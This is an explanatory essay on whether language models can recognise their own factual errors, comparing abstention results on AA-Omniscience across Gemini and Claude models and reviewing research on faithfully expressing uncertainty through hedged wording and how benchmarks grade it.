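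Gemini 4 Carbon, a frontier model, answered only 4–5% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrongly, so at most that share of questions can have produced errors it had no means of catching. Artificial Analysis asked each question only once, so the results don't show how many of these errors Carbon would repeat.

Better recall could correct errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, but not errors it makes through ignorance. Errors of the first kind aren't necessarily failures to recognise a gap in knowledge, since there may be no gap.

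### Confessions that did not carry over

Yona and colleagues also draw on *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They say it showed that training can lead models to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability did not transfer to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't learn to report errors that it doesn't represent internally.

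A simpler reason to expect a difference is that a model that breaks an instruction can usually compare the instruction with what it did, because both are in the text it has just processed. But if it writes that Racim was born on May 3, 1896, nothing in the text marks the date as false. To confess the error, the model would have to recall the right date, or at least detect that its recall was unreliable, and it lacked this ability when it answered. The failure to confess suggests that models find factual errors harder to report than broken rules, but it leaves open whether the hidden states contain some sign of those errors.

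Failure to transfer is weaker evidence that a model can't recognize its errors than failure after direct training. Terven and colleagues trained a selector directly to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, and it worked fairly well on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, abstaining removed a much larger share of GPT-5-mini's errors than of its right answers. Both models must therefore have some information about which of their answers are wrong, though neither separates wrong answers cleanly from right ones.

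The finding that reasoning can increase hallucinations is even more ambiguous. Yona and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards models for completing an answer. Such training would increase guessing both in models that discriminate poorly and in models that discriminate well but aren't rewarded for using that ability.

### Learning facts and learning limits

Long-run results on AA-Omniscience fit the claim that most progress has come from knowing more facts. Most of the gain between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 came from additional right answers. Even the small fall in wrong answers may be due to knowledge, because a model that learns a fact it used to get wrong turns an error into a right answer.

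There is at least one large exception. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) attributes a 17-point gain in net score to the new model guessing less often when it didn't know the answer.

Developers' results so far are also an uncertain guide to what is possible. If developers mainly reward accuracy, models will improve mainly by knowing more, whether or not it is hard to teach them to recognize what they don't know. The results up to 2025 therefore fit both Yona and colleagues' conjecture and the rival explanation that models are rewarded for guessing.

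"Knowing more" can also mean either storing more facts or recalling more of those already stored. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model had not stored from 85% to 23%, but the larger model couldn't recall many of the newly stored facts. Recall failures made up more than 70% of the facts GPT-5.2 didn't know, and this share was larger in stronger models. Frontier models had already stored nearly all of these Wikipedia facts, so further progress on them would have to come mostly from better recall or from better recognition of when recall has failed.

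### Knowledge that answers do not show

A model that has stored a fact but answers wrongly might contain a sign of its mistake. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) studies this "hidden knowledge", meaning facts that a model encodes but doesn't express in its answers. If researchers can find the right answer inside a model when it gives a wrong one, the model's ordinary confidence leaves out useful information.

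Yona and colleagues respond to this objection. They consider the search for hidden truth worthwhile and accept that it may ease the trade-off. But they argue that relying on it requires the strong assumption that one universal representation of truth covers the whole long tail of facts, and they doubt that such a representation exists.

That is a higher standard than abstention requires. Eliminating every error might require a universal marker, but several partial signals, each useful for some topics or kinds of mistake, could still save many right answers. Selective answering improves whenever a new signal ranks some right answers above wrong ones that the old signals could not distinguish from them.

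Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out some hidden knowledge that appears to be accessible only through a model's internals. In their own tests, recall depended partly on the form of the question. Each fact came from a Wikipedia passage that mentioned one detail, such as a name, before another. Direct questions asked for the later detail, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

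The models' disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice, with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could therefore recognise some answers that they couldn't produce.

However, a model that can recognise a right answer may still fail to notice a wrong one. A multiple-choice question supplies the right answer, but a model checking its own reply may have only the wrong one. Similarly, a person might name the wrong composer without noticing the mistake, yet immediately pick the right name from a list. To catch errors through recognition, a system would have to generate several candidate answers, including the right one, and then choose it. Current confidence scores, including Xi and colleagues' probe,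 work poorly for this kind of choice.

Reasoning before answering gives more direct evidence that models can recover stored facts. Models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly this way, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was worst. For example, reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

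Calderon and colleagues found that models designed to reason gave the right answer more consistently when they reasoned. They therefore reject the idea that reasoning improves these models' accuracy mainly by leading them to try more varied answers. The added consistency could also help the models abstain, because agreement between samples will separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly if only the right ones become more consistent. But if reasoning makes wrong answers equally consistent, accuracy will improve and discrimination may not.

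These findings complicate the idea of a boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't. A model may be able to answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To recognise its limits, it would have to predict whether it can recall the fact when asked a particular question, and an estimate of its overall knowledge of Oasis might mislead it. The same problem arises in deciding whether to reason. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning, and they note that to reason only when necessary, a model has to recognise when direct recall is insufficient.

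Yona co-wrote both papers, and their conclusions are compatible. Many errors may come from failed recall, while the model still can't reliably tell when recall has failed. But the recall results weaken the idea that the model must abstain to avoid each of these errors, because it can answer some of the questions correctly instead.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Comparing these two models is close to an experiment on whether abstaining more often loses correct answers. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 88% for the first and 50% for the second. Since accuracy barely changed, the second model gave about 43% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones.

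The simulated model would have paid more for the same reduction. To keep only 57% of its wrong answers, its threshold t must satisfy

(1 − t)^1.3 = 0.57,

which gives t = 0.35. It would then lose 0.35^1.8, or 15%, of its right answers. A loss of that size would have reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 56% to about 47.5%, well below the 55% that Artificial Analysis listed for its successor.

This is evidence against the simulation's assumptions, but not necessarily against weak discrimination. If the two models are treated as one model before and after it began to abstain, r is 55/56 = 0.98 and w is 0.57, so the formula gives an AUROC of 0.71, the same as in the simulation. The formula usually underestimates AUROC, but even at 0.71 a model could make a first cut in its errors while losing few correct answers if it could easily spot its worst guesses, as the invented Model E could. Gemini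 3.1 Pro was still wrong on more than a fifth of the questions, so we can't tell from its results how many correct answers it would lose by reducing its error rate to 5%.

Treating the two models as one is also a large assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been able to answer more questions than Gemini 3 Pro but abstained on some of them. Suppose it would have got 63% of the questions right if it had answered them all. Since its actual accuracy was 55%, it would have lost 13% of its right answers by abstaining, about what the simulated model would lose for the same reduction in errors. That 63% is only about 7 percentage points above Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. Artificial Analysis counted reasoning and knowledge among the new model's biggest improvements, so new knowledge could have hidden a real loss of correct answers.

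### Gemini 4 Carbon

Carbon is a more demanding test because it made far fewer errors. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, the net score and hallucination rate published by Artificial Analysis imply that it got about 58.6% of the questions right and 4.6% wrong. If its forced-answer accuracy is F, it kept

r = 0.586 / F

of its right answers and

w = 0.046 / (1 − F)

of its wrong ones. F is unpublished, so the estimates below are only an illustration, worked out from rounded scores and three assumed values. With F at 70%, for example, r is 0.837 and w is 0.153, and the AUROC is (1 + 0.837 − 0.153) / 2 = 0.84. The last column gives the loss for Yona and colleagues' simulated model if it had to remove the same share of its errors.

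| Assumed forced-answer accuracy | Wrong answers kept | AUROC | Right answers Carbon loses | Right answers the simulated model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13% | 0.89 | 10% | 66% |
| 70% | 15% | 0.84 | 16% | 62% |
| 75% | 18% | 0.80 | 22% | 57% |

At all three values, Carbon loses far fewer right answers than the simulated model. The AUROC estimates are probably too low, since they use only one point on the curve. If the rest of the curve were shaped roughly as in the simulation, the AUROC would be about 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89 respectively. Yona and colleagues wrote that 0.95 was far above the AUROC of any method then reported for questions that depend on knowledge.

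The assumed values may be wrong, but the error would have to be large for the simulation to match Carbon. Carbon would lose as large a share of its right answers as the simulated model only if its forced-answer accuracy were about 87%. The highest accuracy on the benchmark was 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon's accuracy may have been 19 percentage points higher than that, but nothing in the published results suggests it.

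Carbon's result also bears on a graph that Yona and colleagues use to illustrate the conjecture. They plotted the 2025 results from SimpleQA Verified and found no model with both high reliability and high usefulness. Most models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the cautious ones withheld correct answers.

Part of that region was empty because no model knew enough. A model that knew 55% of the answers and recognised every gap would have an attempted accuracy of 100%, but its accuracy would still be 55%. The important measures for the conjecture are how far attempted accuracy exceeds accuracy and how many right answers the model withholds to achieve this. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon's accuracy was about 59% and its attempted accuracy about 93%, leaving aside partly right answers. AA-Omniscience uses different questions, so these figures shouldn't be added to the graph, but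 none of the 2025 models on the graph combined similar accuracy with so few errors.

This does not prove that Carbon recognises its own errors in the way the conjecture rules out, because it might rely partly on the question, for example by declining whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Yona and colleagues warn that a model can learn such a rule for expressing doubt without detecting anything about its own state. The rule could produce a good AUROC on a test with 42 topics of varying difficulty and then fail on other questions. Seo and colleagues' method of subtracting what the question alone predicts would help to separate reliance on the question from recognition of errors.

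The table also treats partly right answers as abstentions, so the estimates credit Carbon with slightly more caution than it showed.

Results from Gemini 4 Argon suggest that removing the last errors may still mean losing several right answers for each error avoided. Per 100 questions, Argon gave at least 9 fewer right answers than Carbon and at most 3 fewer wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts, Argon declined a group of questions on which Carbon was right at least three times out of four. Argon may know less than Carbon, in which case it lost fewer right answers to caution than this comparison implies. If it knows as much, the trade-off that Yona and colleagues describe remains, but at a much lower error rate than their simulation implied.

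## Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

A model that is unsure of an answer can also give it with a warning. Asked for Mohammed Racim's birthday, it could reply "possibly June 24, 1898" instead of stating that wrong date as fact or declining to answer. Yona and colleagues propose counting a wrong answer as a hallucination only if it is given without suitable qualification. They treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

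Yona and colleagues conjecture that abstention unavoidably loses some right answers, and the proposal is meant to avoid that loss. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it describes each answer as "likely" instead of declining to give it, the user gets all 60 right answers and knows that any of the 100 may be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything.

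The wording has to match the model's confidence in each answer, because a model that hedges everything equally doesn't show the user which answers are more doubtful. Yona and colleagues call this match faithful uncertainty. It compares the wording with the model's own consistency, not with the facts. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that this is achievable in principle because it doesn't require the model to know whether the answer is true.

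### Measuring faithfulness

The definitions come from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They measure intrinsic confidence in a claim A by asking the same question k more times and counting contradictions:

confidence(A) = 1 − (1/k) × (number of the k answers that contradict A).

A less precise answer counts as agreement, since "1896" doesn't contradict "June 24, 1896".

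Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds. It is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only from the response R to the question Q:

decisiveness(A) = P(A is true | R, Q).

For a response containing n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|.

Suppose a model replies that Racim was "probably" born on June 24, 1896, and this wording conveys a probability of 0.65. If 6 of 10 further samples agree with the date and 4 contradict it, the model's confidence is 0.6 and its faithfulness is 1 − |0.65 − 0.6| = 0.95. Faithfulness would fall to 0.6 if the model stated the date flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, or if its wording conveyed a probability of only 0.2. The score penalises too much doubt as well as too little, and it doesn't depend on whether the date is right.

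A second language model usually judges how decisive an answer is, and its judgments can be poor. Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that their judge generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". But when Liu, Yona and colleagues tested that set-up on 300 hedged answers in *MetaFaith* (2025), the correlation between its scores and human ratings was only 0.21. Their own judge reached 0.67, so small differences between papers may come from the judges rather than the models.

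### What a score of 0.5 means

Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers would favour models that are usually confident. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, so an average confidence of 0.8 would give it a score of 0.8.

Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this. It excludes questions the model declines to answer, sorts the remaining answers into ten equally wide bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness in each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, which averages to 0.5 across all ten.

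Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) repeats this interpretation, but it holds only for some kinds of unrelated wording. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, and the model's confidence covers the whole range, then

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2.

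| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Very likely | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Likely | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Possible | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that put "possibly" before every answer would score 0.75, even though it would hedge equally on answers it would repeat and answers it would not. A model can therefore score 0.7 either because its hedges partly follow its confidence or because it hedges indiscriminately. To tell which, researchers also have to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

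Yona and colleagues report that state-of-the-art models usually score between 0.5 and 0.7. In the 2024 study, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, because they stated almost everything decisively. When told to hedge, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure, and GPT-4 reached 0.63. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

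Liu and colleagues later tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and problems. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without instructions to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with whichever simple instruction worked best on each set.

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the range doesn't describe Gemini 4 Carbon or its rivals. But *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes faithful expression as a challenge even for frontier models.

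*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores the individual steps of a model's reasoning and uses a variant of the measure called cMFG*. This variant puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, weights the bins by their width, and covers only the range of confidence that the model uses. These changes make the estimates more stable, but a model that always used the same wording, expressing confidence in the middle of that range, would still score at least about 0.75.

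### Better prompts

MetaFaith tries to improve faithfulness through the prompt alone. A language model writes instructions that describe the model under test as very good at sensing its own uncertainty, and adds examples of hedging language. Liu and colleagues tested 20 versions of these instructions on PopQA, half written by GPT-4o and half by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested versions with the hedging language but without the description. The ranges below show the averages for the two writers:

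| Model | Simple instruction to hedge | Hedging language only | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of each model's gain came from the hedging language. None of the scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer with "possibly", so cMFG alone doesn't show that the models' wording became more informative.

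Human judges preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple instruction, with an 83% win rate, counting only outright wins. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same, but in a 2026 paper, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, who all worked on MetaFaith, list lower accuracy among the drawbacks of this kind of prompting.

### Training models to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own answers with hedges added. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, measured how often the other samples contradicted each answer, and added a phrase that matched the resulting confidence, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9. This doesn't require an answer key, because the hedge depends only on agreement between samples.

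They tried working the hedge into the sentence and adding it at the end. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA:

| Model version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The gains also appeared on two other question sets, where the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 and 0.77 with hedges inside the sentence. Its accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with the ordinary prompt.

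The model's score of 0.78 is barely above what it would have scored by saying "possibly" with every answer, but its wording varied widely. Eikema and colleagues list how often it used each phrase. If the same mix of phrases had been attached to its answers at random, the score would have been about 0.63, assuming each phrase's decisiveness is the middle of its range. The difference of about 0.15 is good evidence that the training made the wording follow the model's confidence.

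It is less clear whether the resulting answers are useful. The model described 54% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. This reply accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, since its samples name several different directors, but the user learns little more from it than from "I don't know".

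Liu, Caciularu and colleagues criticise these sentence templates as repetitive and unnatural. They use reinforcement learning to make a model give a faithful confidence score for each sentence, and then have another model turn the scores into suitable hedges. During training, the model also predicts what share of its scores will be close to its intrinsic confidence. The accuracy of this prediction is

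Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

When a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the part of the training signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 90% and the actual share is 60%, Z is 0.91, so the multiplier is 1.91 instead of the maximum of 2. The researchers report results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning, and say accuracy stayed about the same across ten tasks. On qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, human judges preferred the method's hedging to the strongest earlier method's 96% of the time on average.

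### Faithful but wrong

Even a perfectly faithful model would state some errors with complete certainty. If it gives the same wrong birthday in all ten samples, its confidence is 1, so the faithful wording is to state that birthday without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". They still count them as hallucinations, and say that only further knowledge can remove them. Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

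Faithful hedges can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the confidence behind them does. Suppose the scores of the invented models A and B from earlier measure intrinsic confidence. A says "likely" about all 100 answers, so the user can't tell which 40 are wrong. B states 50 answers firmly, 45 of them right, and expresses doubt about the other 50, of which 15 are right. By answering those 50 instead of abstaining, B gives its user 15 more right answers, but mixed with 35 wrong ones. The doubtful answers may help a user who can check them but are of little use otherwise.

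The argument for keeping these answers also assumes that intrinsic confidence is calibrated. If a model repeats some answers 85% of the time but only half of them are right, the faithful phrase, "very likely", will mislead the user. This is a realistic concern because Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training can make a model's repeated answers overconfident. Yona and colleagues list preserving a base model's uncertainty through post-training as an open problem.

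### Fewer hallucinations without more right answers

Changing the definition of hallucination can lower the number of hallucinations without correcting any answers. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, all without hedging. It then learns to add "I think" to 25 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. If those hedges are suitable, its hallucinations fall from 30 to 5 under the new definition, but it still gives 30 wrong answers.

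The change may still help users. Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues which suggests that expressions of uncertainty can make people rely less on a model's wrong answers. But a developer who reported only the fall from 30 to 5 would hide that the number of errors had not changed and that the model had also expressed doubt about 20 right answers.

Yona and colleagues respond to a related objection, that their proposal could divert effort from making models more accurate. They want developers to keep expanding models' knowledge and have them express the uncertainty that remains. They also reject hedging every answer equally, because it is uninformative. This answers the objection, but anyone using the new definition would still need to report a count of all wrong answers.

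### Do users want hedged answers?

People may prefer decisive answers and see frequent hedging as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, and that a long answer can flag one doubtful date or line of code without interrupting the rest.

The reply is weaker for factoid questions, where the doubtful date may be the whole answer. The 83% result for MetaFaith shows only that people preferred one way of expressing uncertainty to another, because Liu and colleagues compared MetaFaith with another prompt that asked for hedging. It doesn't show whether people prefer hedged answers to decisive ones. If people prefer decisive answers, training on human preferences will work against faithful hedging.

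### No credit for a hedge

Current benchmarks also give developers little reason to teach hedging. SimpleQA Verified grades the answer that a reply commits to, so a hedge doesn't change the grade of a right or a wrong answer. Haas and colleagues list as incorrect, for example, a reply that Barack Obama's child may be named James, but that the user should confirm this. (Their results table has a column headed "Hedged", but it lists the share of questions not attempted.)

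A model can even lose points by replacing abstentions with honest hedges. Suppose it gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. It then gives a hedged answer to each of those 40 and gets 8 right:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 62.5 | 40 |
| Hedges when unsure | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58 | 16 |

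Accuracy rises, but it would rise just as much if the model stated all 40 guesses as facts.

Yona and colleagues, whose lead author also helped to create SimpleQA Verified, acknowledge that benchmarks focus on factual accuracy and say that model development would have to change. One possible grading rule is the Brier score, with decisiveness (how sure an answer sounds) in place of stated confidence. It would deduct 1 point for a wrong answer stated as certain, but only 0.25 for one worded to convey a probability of 0.5. It would also deduct 0.25 for a right answer with the same hedge, so a model that hedged everything would lose points even when it was right. Unlike faithfulness, this rule would penalise an error that the model repeats every time, but it would need a judge that can measure decisiveness reliably.
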